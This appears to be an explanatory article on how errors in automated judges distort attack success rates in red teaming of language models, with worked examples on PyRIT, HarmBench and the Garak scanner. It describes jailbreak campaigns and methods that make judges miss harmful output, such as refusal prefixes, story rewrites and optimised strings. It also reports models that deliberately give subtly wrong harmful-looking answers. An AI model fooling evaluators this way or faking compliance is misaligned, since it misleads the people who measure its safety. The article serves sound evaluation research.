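# How judge errors distort automated red teaming results and the decision to stop testing

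## How an automated red teaming loop works and where judge errors enter

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they learn its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. With language models, this mostly means writing prompts that try to draw out something the developer has ruled out, such as instructions for a crime, private data, or abuse. At first, people wrote the prompts and read the replies themselves. In automated red teaming, one program produces attacks in bulk and another, the judge, decides which of them worked.

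Judges sometimes mark harmless replies as successful attacks and harmful replies as failed attacks. How much these errors matter depends on how testers use the verdicts, and many testing tools use them for more than recording results.

### The loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the basic design in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. A "red" language model writes test questions, the target (the AI model or system under test) answers them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text scores each answer. They put half a million generated questions to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%).

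One attack prompt or conversation, together with the target's response, is an *attempt*. The whole series of attempts against a target before testing stops is a *campaign*. In that first experiment the attempts had nothing to do with one another: the red model wrote its questions without seeing any answers. Many later tools feed the answers back. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft (2024) released after its own red team had used it, is a fair example. The documentation of PyRIT describes a multi-turn attack as a cycle:

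1. An attacker model writes a prompt, drawing on the target's earlier responses and their scores.
2. The software sends the prompt to the target, sometimes after converting it into another form.
3. The judge scores the response against the stated objective.
4. The score goes back to the attacker model as feedback for the next prompt.
5. The cycle repeats until the judge reports the objective achieved or the conversation reaches its limit, ten turns by default.

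A single judge score can be used in up to three ways. Testers count it towards the attack success rate (ASR), it guides the next attempt, and it can end the search. In PyRIT, one component handles both the guiding and the stopping. It declares success when a numeric score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, and it passes the judge's written reasons to the attacker.

Other tools divide the work differently. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, a documentation page for a toolkit that builds AI agents, distinguishes the threshold at which an attack stops from the evaluator that decides whether it counts as a breach. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model converses with the target, and a judge scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. The judge scores each transcript only after the conversation ends, so its errors cannot misdirect that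 conversation.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of judge: rules that look for keywords or patterns, such as stock refusal phrases, and language models that grade the response, often against written criteria. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they catch only the patterns someone wrote down. Trained classifiers like the one Perez and colleagues used are also common. With any of these judges, the success rate depends on both the target and the judge, so a different judge can produce a different rate from the same responses.

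### Why judges replaced human reviewers

Testers automate red teaming because it requires many prompts. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers have to try each approach several times, even when they are looking for one kind of harm in one product. Microsoft says that in an exercise on one of its Copilot systems, its red team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the responses in hours instead of weeks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a later Microsoft account, describes a major shift from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support.

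Research attacks can need far more attempts than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, includes a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single harmful request. For the hundred requests in that audit, that is up to a million responses per target. At a minute each, one reviewer working forty hours a week would need about eight years to label them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) began *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark, from the same complaint that manual red teaming scales poorly. They made the judge part of the metric by defining the success rate as the share of test cases that a classifier marks as successful.

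People still check some of the results. One practitioner in the interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) hired crowd workers to find out whether the automatic classifier's verdicts were "good enough to believe or not". Perez and colleagues advised using a classifier with many false positives only to find candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm. This helps with false positives, but reviewers who read only flagged replies will never see the harmful ones the judge missed, which Perez and colleagues considered the worse error. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), researchers rarely check the automated judges behind the success rates they publish.

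### Two ways to be wrong

Calling a verdict wrong requires a standard to compare it with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the true criterion of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks company policy, from the judge, which only approximates it. Testers generally cannot apply the true criterion to every response, so they use a reference label instead, usually from careful human review. A *genuine success* is an attempt that meets the stated criterion according to that label.

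*A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label responses by whether the target went along with the harmful request, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. A judge that scored responses on whether the code worked would often disagree with those labels without being defective, because it would be using a different criterion.

Measured against a set of reference labels, a judge has two error rates. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes. The false-negative rate, β, is the share of genuine successes that it marks as failures, and 1 − β is the judge's recall. Because the two rates have different denominators, the number of errors of each type also depends on the base rate, π, which is the share of all attempts that genuinely succeed.

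Take a campaign of 2,000 attempts with π = 0.05, and a judge with α = 0.10 and β = 0.15. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic; real judges do both much better and much worse.) On average the verdicts fall out like this:

| | Judge marks a success | Judge marks a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine success | 85 (recall, 1 − β = 0.85) | 15 (false negatives, β = 0.15) | 100 |
| Failed attempt | 190 (false positives, α = 0.10) | 1,710 (1 − α = 0.90) | 1,900 |
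| Total | 275 | 1,725 | 2,000 |

The judge flags 275 attempts, so the observed success rate is 13.75% when the true rate is 5%. The judge is still almost 90% accurate overall. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a judge, because one that marked every attempt as a failure would be 95% accurate while missing every successful attack.

The rate here is calculated per attempt. Many published rates are calculated per goal instead, and count a goal as met if any one of several attempts at it succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers can raise a per-goal rate just by sampling more attempts.

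### The observed success rate

Flags come from two places. A share π of the attempts are genuine successes, and the judge flags 1 − β of those. The other 1 − π are failures, and the judge flags α of those. Adding the two gives

observed rate = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α = α + π(1 − α − β) = α + πJ

where J = 1 − α − β is the judge's discrimination, also called Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags have no connection with the truth. In the example J is 0.75, and 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.1375, as in the table.

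The α in this formula is a floor on the observed success rate, so with this judge the rate is 10% even when no attack succeeds. J is the slope, so a change of one percentage point in the true rate changes the observed rate by only three quarters of a point. If the developer patches the target and halves the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the observed rate falls from 13.75% to about 11.9%, a drop of only about a seventh.

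Chouldechova and colleagues use the same formula to show how one judge can make two equally vulnerable targets look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both targets, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are more often misses on the first target and more often false alarms on the second.

The bias also changes direction, at a point that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out for automated judges in general. Subtract the true rate from the observed one:

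observed rate − true rate = α + πJ − π = α − π(α + β)

This difference is zero when π = α/(α + β), which in the example is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. The judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below 40% and understates it when the true rate is above 40%. For example, if 70% of attempts succeeded, the judge would report 62.5%. At a true rate of 40%, the judge misses 120 of the 800 genuine successes and wrongly flags 120 of the 1,200 failures as successes. These errors cancel, so the reported rate is correct even though 240 verdicts are wrong.

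A campaign against a well-defended target will usually be far below the crossing point, so overstatement is the error to expect. Given α and β, one can solve the formula for π, but estimating them requires human labels.

### Precision, and why rare successes are hard to believe

A developer who wants to fix the target cares less about the rate than about the list of flagged attempts. The share of that list that is genuine is the judge's *precision*. Bayes' rule, the standard method for turning "how often does a genuine success get a flag?" into "how often is a flag a genuine success?", gives

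precision = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

In the example this is 0.0425/0.1375, or 85 out of 275, which is 31%. More than two thirds of the reported successes are false, even though the judge is wrong about only one failed attempt in ten. There are simply so many failed attempts for it to be wrong about. With the same judge and other base rates:

| True success rate (π) | Observed rate | Precision |
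|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 85% |
| 20% | 25% | 68% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 49% |
| 5% | 13.75% | 31% |
| 1% | 10.75% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |

The safer the target, the less likely it is that a flagged response is a real failure. Between the last two rows, the true rate falls tenfold, but the observed rate barely changes.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, encountered this problem with a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that the scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. They calculate that a pattern-matching scorer with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, which are rough values for such scorers, has a precision of about 14% when 5% of responses are successful jailbreaks.

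They also give a shortcut, which is to divide recall by the false-positive rate, α, and multiply the odds of a genuine success by that ratio. Their scorer has a ratio of 3. The judge in the running example has a ratio of 8.5, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 8.5 to 19, again a precision of 31%. At low base rates, the most effective way to improve precision is to lower α. If the example judge caught every genuine success, its precision would rise only to 34%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 47%.

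Some false negatives come from how attempts are recorded. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT recorded an attempt as a failed attack when its scorer could not evaluate it because a call had failed or the provider had blocked the response. If a fifth of the genuine successes were recorded this way, recall would fall from 85% to 68% without any change in the judge. Noumi and colleagues expect that the attack was working in a disproportionate number of the blocked and cut-off responses, and they recommend reporting attempts that could not be evaluated as a separate category.

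These calculations use average error rates for one set of attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with the attack, the target and the kind of harmful request, so a rate measured on one campaign may not hold for the next, or even throughout the same campaign if the attacks change.

### What a wrong verdict costs in each job

Judge errors do the least damage when the verdicts are only counted. Each error changes the total by one attempt in 2,000, and a false positive exactly cancels a false negative, leaving a bias of α − π(α + β) in the measured success rate. The responses are also saved, so a better judge can rescore them later.

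Choosing which kind of attack to try next is a version of what statisticians call a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler has a limited number of coins and a row of machines, each of which pays out at a different, unknown rate. Playing only the machine that has done best so far may miss a better one that started badly, but spreading the coins evenly wastes most of them on poor machines. A bandit algorithm uses the result of each play to decide which machine to try next. In red teaming, the machines are kinds of attack, each coin is an attempt, and a payout is a successful attack.

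Unlike a slot machine's payout, the red team's reward is a judge's verdict, which can be wrong. If the judge has the same error rates for every kind of attack, the best kind still gets the highest reported success rate in the long run, since α + πJ rises with π whenever J is above zero. The gaps between attacks are narrower, so finding the best one takes more attempts. Unequal error rates do more harm. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 5% of the time and the judge reports 13.75%, as before, while a second kind never succeeds but produces garbled replies that the judge flags 20% of the time. The algorithm will tend to put most of its remaining attempts into the second kind. Rescoring the responses afterwards cannot fix this, because the attempts that would have revealed the target's real weakness were never made.

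An automated search can learn to produce whatever its judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. When Perez and colleagues trained their red model to maximise the classifier's score, the share of flagged replies rose above 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Those replies may well have been offensive, but the search had narrowed to a single pattern that the classifier rewarded, and it would have done the same for a pattern that merely fooled the classifier. Mazeika and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the final results with a classifier that the attack did not optimise against. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attacker that plans over many turns, acknowledges that a wrong verdict partway through a conversation can also redirect the turns after it.

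Deciding when to end the search is an *optimal stopping problem*. Someone selling a house, for example, receives offers one at a time. Each week of waiting costs money, a refused offer is gone, and a better one may not arrive. The seller needs a rule for accepting an offer that weighs the cost of waiting against the likely benefit. A red team faces a similar choice after every attempt. It can stop with what it has found or pay for another attempt, and after a long run of failures it has to decide whether to give up.

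When a campaign ends at the first judged success, a single verdict can settle the outcome. If attempts are independent and have the error rates of the running example, the campaign will last about seven attempts on average (1/0.1375), and the success that ends it has a 31% chance of being genuine, which is the judge's precision. Reaching a success that is both genuine and recognised by the judge would take about 24 attempts on average (1/0.0425). A false positive ends the campaign, so no later false negative can offset it. If the judge instead misses a successful attack, the testers continue making attempts, or run out of budget and report that the target held.

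## A fixed benchmark scored once: HarmBench

HarmBench is the simplest case, because testers use the judge's verdicts only to calculate a final percentage. They prepare all the attacks in advance, collect one response to each, and run the judge once on each response. A wrong verdict can change only the final percentage and any comparisons of models or attacks based on it.

Mazeika and colleagues released the benchmark in early 2024. They had counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work on automated red teaming, and could not tell from the published results which attacks worked best. HarmBench gave everyone the same 510 harmful behaviours (400 using text alone, 110 that include an image), the same settings and the same judge. An attack method turns each behaviour into a set of test prompts. The target answers each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token,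 or word fragment, so that repeating a prompt gives the same response. The classifier then compares the response with the behaviour. For a behaviour y, an attack method g and a target f, the attack success rate is

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where x_1 to x_N are the test prompts, f_T(x_i) is the target's response to one of them, T is the number of tokens it may generate, and c is the classifier, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is a rate per attempt. Mazeika and colleagues fixed T at 512 after finding that response length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% under the text-matching judges that earlier papers used.

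For most behaviours, HarmBench uses a classifier that is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the job. Before adopting it, HarmBench tested several classifiers on awkward responses, such as a refusal that goes on to comply or a harmful answer to a different request, and many of the older classifiers failed. The first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Most of those models are now only of historical interest, but researchers were still auditing the classifier in 2026.

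### The classifier against human labels

Mazeika and colleagues published the responses they had used to validate their classifier, each with labels from three people. Yang Gao's audit, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took 596 of these, treated the majority label as correct, and compared four judges with it. One was the HarmBench classifier. The others were small general-purpose language models, two from the Qwen family and one called Phi, with a short prompt asking whether the response complied with the harmful request. People had labelled 270 of the responses as successes, a true rate of 45%. Gao reports precision and recall, from which one can work back to the counts:

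| Judge | Successes found (of 270) | Failures flagged (of 326) | Precision | J | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 (97%) | 52 (16%) | 83% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 (65%) | 41 (13%) | 81% | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 (17%) | 3 (0.9%) | 94% | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 (6%) | 2 (0.6%) | 89% | 0.05 | 3% |

So the same responses score anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Gao concludes that the trained classifier flags too much and the prompted models miss too much. That describes the two Qwen judges well, but Phi makes both kinds of error. It flags nearly as many failed attacks as the classifier does and also misses a third of the successful ones.

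The low recall should not count against prompted judges in general. Gao used models with three to seven billion parameters, compressed them to run on a single free graphics processor, and did not tune the prompt. A judge built on one of the leading commercial models, which Gao left for later work, might do far better.

Gao suggests a rough correction: multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 0.53 × 0.83 = 0.44, very close to the true rate. It doesn't help with the Qwen judges, whose problem is missed successes. It also works only if the precision comes from the same data as the reported rate, as Gao recommends, because precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the classifier kept the error rates in the table but scored a target on which 5% of attacks succeed, it would report 20%. Multiplying by 0.83 gives 17%, still more than three times the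 true rate, because the classifier's precision at this base rate is about 24%. Solving observed = α + πJ for π avoids this problem and gives (0.20 − 0.16)/0.81, or 5%, but it assumes that α and β have stayed the same.

### Error rates that move with the wording

There is good evidence that they do not. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around the harmful part, which was left unchanged. This changed the HarmBench classifier's verdict on 3.4% of them and the prompted judges' verdicts on 57% to 100%. A single sentence of refusal at the front was enough to change 39% to 88% of the prompted judges' verdicts. Two people then read 80 of the responses whose verdicts had changed and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful. In two of those five, the refusal sentence had fooled a human reader as well. The classifier did badly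 only against a much stronger attack, in which Gao used its internal weights to compute short strings of text that changed its verdict on 21 out of 30 responses it had confidently flagged.

This matters even when nobody attacks the judge on purpose, because some models apologise or add warnings before complying with a request they should have refused. If a target opened every harmful answer with an apology, and the apologies affected Phi as they did in Gao's test, Phi's recall on that target would fall from 65% to about 40%.

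Style alone can have a similar effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. Human labels for the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed the harmful content. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original wording, 24% as news reports and 36% as stories. Its false-positive rate fell from 22% for the originals to 14% for the stories. The measured success rate would therefore be 55% for the originals and 39% for the stories.

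Other trained judges reacted differently. WildGuard's false-negative rate rose from 2% to 12% on the stories, and ShieldGemma's rose from 50% to 70%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but flagged slightly more of the harmless responses. With only fifty responses of each kind, a change of a few points is one or two verdicts and may be chance, but the HarmBench classifier had twelve extra misses on the stories. That classifier had also withstood Gao's short additions, yet Eiras and colleagues found that it missed 94% of harmful responses when a long enough harmless passage was appended.

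A third set of labels comes from Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. One of them labelled 1,040 responses that two Llama models had given to a single kind of attack, and found 48 successes. That makes it possible to compare the same classifier across several sets of responses:

| Responses scored by the HarmBench classifier | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
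| Gao: 596 from HarmBench's own validation set | 16% | 3% | 0.81 |
| Eiras and colleagues: 100 in original wording | 22% | 12% | 0.66 |
| Eiras and colleagues: the same 100 as stories | 14% | 36% | 0.50 |
| Wan and colleagues: 1,040 from two Llama models | 0.6% | 44% | 0.56 |

The first row is the most favourable to the classifier, and it comes from the data on which the developers had aimed for high accuracy. The false-positive rate in the last row is tiny, probably because most failed attempts in that set were easy to recognise. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the responses, and all eight rejected 918 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removes most of the plain refusals. In a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time about one target's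 answers to unmodified harmful requests, and 58% of the time about another's. A false-positive rate thus depends on the failures as much as on the judge. A target that rambles, plays along or changes the subject will produce more false positives than one that refuses curtly.

### Does a shared judge make comparisons fair?

Most people who use a benchmark want to know which of two models is safer, or which of two attacks is stronger, and care less about the exact rate. Using the same judge for both keeps its errors from changing the ranking, but only under one condition.

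Let two targets, A and B, have true success rates π_A and π_B, and suppose the judge has the same α and β on both. Using the formula for the observed rate,

observed_A − observed_B = (α + π_A J) − (α + π_B J) = J(π_A − π_B)

The false-positive rate cancels, and as long as J is above zero the judge shrinks the gap without reversing it, on average.

Judge errors shrink the measured gap between two success rates, so it takes more attempts to detect. With the judges in Gao's audit, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as 8.1 points under the HarmBench classifier, 5.2 under Phi, and 1.6 and 0.5 under the two Qwen models. If the true rates are 40% and 50%, telling them apart as reliably as a perfect judge would takes about one and a half times as many attempts with the classifier, three and a half times as many with Phi, and eleven times as many with the larger Qwen. More prompts can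 solve this problem, but benchmarks rarely have enough of them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that 75 successes on 150 prompts leave a 95% confidence interval running from 42% to 58%, before any allowance for judge error.

More prompts do not help when the error rates differ between the targets. The gap is then

observed_A − observed_B = (α_A − α_B) + (π_A J_A − π_B J_B)

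and nothing cancels. If the true rates are equal, the observed rates will usually differ anyway, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues of two equally vulnerable targets that scored 46% and 60%. If the true rates differ, the judge can put them in the wrong order.

The error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured are far enough apart to do this. Suppose target A answers in ordinary prose and target B likes to tell stories. Testers make 500 attempts on each. The attacks succeed 40% of the time on A and 50% of the time on B, and the HarmBench classifier has the error rates from the table above:

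| | Target A (plain prose) | Target B (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine successes | 200 (40%) | 250 (50%) |
| Genuine successes the judge finds | 176 | 160 |
| Failures the judge flags | 66 | 35 |
| Reported successes | 242 (48%) | 195 (39%) |

B is ten percentage points weaker than the other target, but the classifier's errors make it look nine points stronger. The true success rate of attacks on B would have to exceed 69% for the classifier to rank the two targets correctly. Running 50,000 attempts instead of 500 would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

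### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a reported success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the probability that an attack of a certain kind makes the target break its developer's policy. To compare two such rates, they say, the underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity.

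They explain coherence with a medical trial, where two-year survival under a new treatment should not be compared with three-year survival under the old one. Published comparisons of attacks have made a similar mistake, comparing a success rate based on one response per goal with one based on the best of 392. HarmBench handles this problem well because it fixes the behaviours, the response length and the way of counting. It also fixes the judge, but that belongs to the second condition, and using the same judge throughout does not ensure that its verdicts are always valid.

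In their section on validity, they examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another benchmark. They found that a compliant answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even a judge that detected compliance perfectly would give a misleading measure of safety on such a set.

Their formula for the observed rate under judge error assumes single attempts and uniform error rates within each target. This fairly describes scoring HarmBench once, but not methods that pick the best of many responses. Their 46% and 60% figures are hypothetical, and their evidence that real judges behave this way is mostly second-hand. They cite an earlier jailbreak study in which two judges frequently mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for compliance, but rarely made this mistake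 with other models. They also suggest that attacks using nonsense strings may confuse the target into giving incoherent answers, which some judges tend to flag. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack, which studies rarely do.

Wan and colleagues have since found a case using human labels. They ran the same attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 requests each. By the human labels, it succeeded 22 times on Llama 2 and 26 times on Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 successes but only 10 of the 26, and all six of its false positives were on Llama 2. It therefore reported success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, which made the newer model look more than twice as robust. OpenAI's moderation tool ranked the models in the opposite order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and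 7.7% for Llama 3, largely because it flagged refusals from Llama 3 that mentioned bombs or weapons.

These are small numbers from a single labeller. After Wan and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons, the moderation tool's gap is statistically significant but the classifier's is not. The other six judges score the two models within a point of each other, so a shared judge does not always mislead. But someone who had only one of these judges could not have known whether it was misleading.

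The evidence is stronger for comparisons between attacks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate 1,361 responses, obtained with 17 attack methods on four models. They ranked the methods by the human ratings and by each of several automated judges. The correlation between two rankings runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The HarmBench classifier's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the human one. For a judge that only searched for refusal phrases, the correlation was −0.39, so it tended to rank less effective attacks higher, even though the same judge scored every attack.

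Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how this can happen. They compared eight attacks on three models. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language came first under keyword matching, with a success rate of 96%, and last under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were, with 2.7%. Without human labels, such a disagreement does not prove which judge was wrong. In this case, reading the responses gave a strong hint. Of 50 final responses from one target, 31 merely translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal, so the keyword judge counted them as successes. (Some of the attacks in this comparison also had more tries per request than others, so the ranking reflects more than the judge.)

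Language-model judges can have the same weakness in a milder form. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), GPT-4o caught every success in a sample of automated attacks but missed some of those that people achieved over several turns. Comparing the two with GPT-4o as the only judge would have understated the human attackers' effectiveness.

A comparison may also be between one model before and after a fix. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a training method that reduced harmful compliance, though outright refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected versions. The models tended instead to change the subject, produce garbled text, or give "pseudo-compliance", which looks like an answer but contains no usable instructions. A judge that only checks for refusals would count nearly all of these responses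 as successful attacks, and the training might appear to have made the model worse.

### What the judge is supposed to detect

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what to count as a success. Of the 16 successes on Llama 3 that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. In one example from Wan and colleagues, the model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The HarmBench classifier treated it as parody, while Llama Guard 3 flagged it for violence. The target had, in a way, done what the prompt asked, but nobody would have believed the story.

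HarmBench's written criterion measures compliance, so an attempt counts as successful if the model exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to. Code that does not run can still count, as it could in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Mazeika and colleagues chose this criterion to measure a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. A weak model that tries to help a criminal and fails has no working safeguard, and a more capable model trained in the same way might succeed.

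Souly and colleagues object that an attacker wants useful information, and that many celebrated jailbreaks do not provide any. They tried to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4 with a claimed success rate of 43% and found the full responses mostly vacuous or incoherent. In their experiments, the attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5 that they convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

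score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful. On the same 0-to-1 scale, keyword matching gave scores averaging 0.48 above the human ratings. The StrongREJECT judge's scores averaged 0.012 above them and the HarmBench classifier's 0.013, so although the classifier was trained on compliance, its scores were on average close to human ratings of how thoroughly the attack had worked.

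Which criterion is better depends on the question. A developer checking whether safety training holds up has good reason to count compliance, as does someone estimating how much help a criminal could get to count usable content. Results are harder to interpret when a paper doesn't say which criterion it uses. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on whatever the judge had learned.

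The same judge can have very different error rates on the same responses, depending on whether compliance or usable harmful content counts as a successful attack. For example, 100 responses might include 60 refusals, 10 with usable harmful instructions, and 30 that look like compliance but would not work. A judge that flags the last two groups gives an attack success rate of 40%. If compliance counts, the judge makes no errors. If only usable content counts, the true rate is 10%, the false-positive rate is 30/90, or 33%, and only a quarter of the flagged responses are true positives.

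Responses of that third kind can be deliberate. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models meet harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are intentionally and subtly wrong. These answers fooled every judge tested that relied on the response alone. Even StrongREJECT's criteria offer little protection, because they reward answers for being specific and convincing, as good fakes are.

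HarmBench's criterion does not settle these cases either. The model must clearly have tried to carry out the request, and a response that appears to be an attempt is sufficient. An apparent attempt is a real one if the model is incompetent, but not if it is deliberately giving a fake answer. A developer could reasonably regard the fake answer as a safeguard that worked, or as a worrying case of a model deceiving its user, and would label it accordingly.

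The tendency to fake compliance varies unpredictably, even within one model family, and more capable models are better at it. If an attack counts as successful only when it produces usable content, a model that fakes compliance will produce false positives and one that simply refuses will not, so using the same judge for both will make the first model look more vulnerable. Panfilov and colleagues could detect the fakes reliably with probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations instead of its output, but outside testers usually have no access to a commercial model's internals.

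Human labels are a weaker remedy than usual, because a subtly wrong answer can fool the reviewer too. Wan and colleagues noticed during their own labelling that someone who programs can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. If the reviewer and the judge both accept the same wrong answers, the measured false-positive rate will be low even when the real one is high. Souly and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. Reviewers can check responses to such questions, but the results are less informative about requests that need real expertise.

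## Changing the judge and keeping the responses: the Garak scanner

The audits of HarmBench's classifier used responses that people had already labelled. Testers who run a vulnerability scanner on their own model usually have only the scanner's report, without human labels. Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu measured how much the report changes when a different judge scores the same responses.

Erez and colleagues used Garak, a popular open-source scanner that comes with prepared attacks, sorted into categories, and its own judges, called detectors. Most of the detectors (82%) are rules, and the rest are models. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against three targets: Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. With up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per target, they collected about 23,000 responses. The built-in detectors and a language model, Grok-4.1, each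 scored every response. Grok-4.1 had the same general instructions for every category. The targets ran on settings that make their output nearly repeatable, so many responses from the second and third runs are probably near-copies of those from the first, and they provide less evidence than 23,000 independent responses would.

### How often the judges disagreed

The disagreement rate, D, is the share of responses on which two judges give different verdicts. It was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. The lowest rate was 1.3%, in the Continuation category, and the highest was 97%, in Misleading. Two judges tossing coins would disagree about half the time, so a rate of 97% suggests opposite definitions of success more than carelessness.

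A high disagreement rate does not by itself mean that the two success rates are far apart. Let b be the share of all responses that only the first judge flags, and c the share that only the second flags. Then

D = b + c

ASR₁ − ASR₂ = b − c

The two success rates can differ by at most D and can be identical. If the judges disagree on 60 of 300 responses, D is 20%. The first judge's success rate is then 20 points higher than the second's if the first judge flagged all 60, the same if it flagged 30, and 20 points lower if it flagged none.

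The same algebra applies when reference labels replace the second judge. Then b is the number of false positives, c is the number of false negatives, and D is the share of wrong verdicts. A judge that is wrong about a fifth of the responses can misstate the success rate by up to 20 percentage points, but the judge's error rate alone does not show whether the reported success rate is too high, too low or correct.

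Without reference labels, disagreement is even less informative. Exactly one judge is wrong about each disputed response, so the two judges' error shares add up to at least D. The sum can be much higher, because both judges may be wrong where they agree. Erez and colleagues used D as a filter, taking only the 22 categories above 5% to the next stage. Any errors the two judges shared in the other three categories went unnoticed.

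### Replacing the detectors

To decide which judge was right, Erez and colleagues brought in another language model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It worked through a fixed series of checks on each response without seeing the earlier verdicts. Counting its labels as correct, the built-in detectors were right 72% of the time across the 22 categories and Grok 89%. The averages hide a wide spread:

| Attack category | Built-in detectors | Grok-4.1 |
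|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | 21% | 95% |
| Divergence | 37% | 100% |
| Topic | 51% | 60% |
| Encoding | 72% | 74% |
| TAP | 82% | 75% |
| Leak Replay | 88% | 79% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100% | 98% |
| Average of all 22 | 72% | 89% |

The first three rows account for about three fifths of Grok's lead. In the other 19 categories, Grok averages 88% and the detectors average 81%, which is a useful but much smaller improvement. Reversing every verdict in the Misleading category would have made its detector 98% accurate, so fixing it didn't require paying for a language model.

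The built-in detectors did better than Grok in four categories. In three of them, an attack succeeds if the target produces a particular string: a terminal control code (ANSI Escape), a test signature for antivirus or spam filters (AV Spam Scanning), or a missing piece of a known text (Leak Replay). The detectors did better there because a rule can check for a string exactly. On Leak Replay they also beat the two other language models that Erez and colleagues tried, GPT-4o and Phi-4, by more than 25 points. This explanation doesn't cover the fourth category, TAP, which is a set of jailbreak prompts. Phi-4 was right 94% of the time on TAP, although it was the weakest of the three language models overall, so the problem seems to be with Grok rather than with language models in general.

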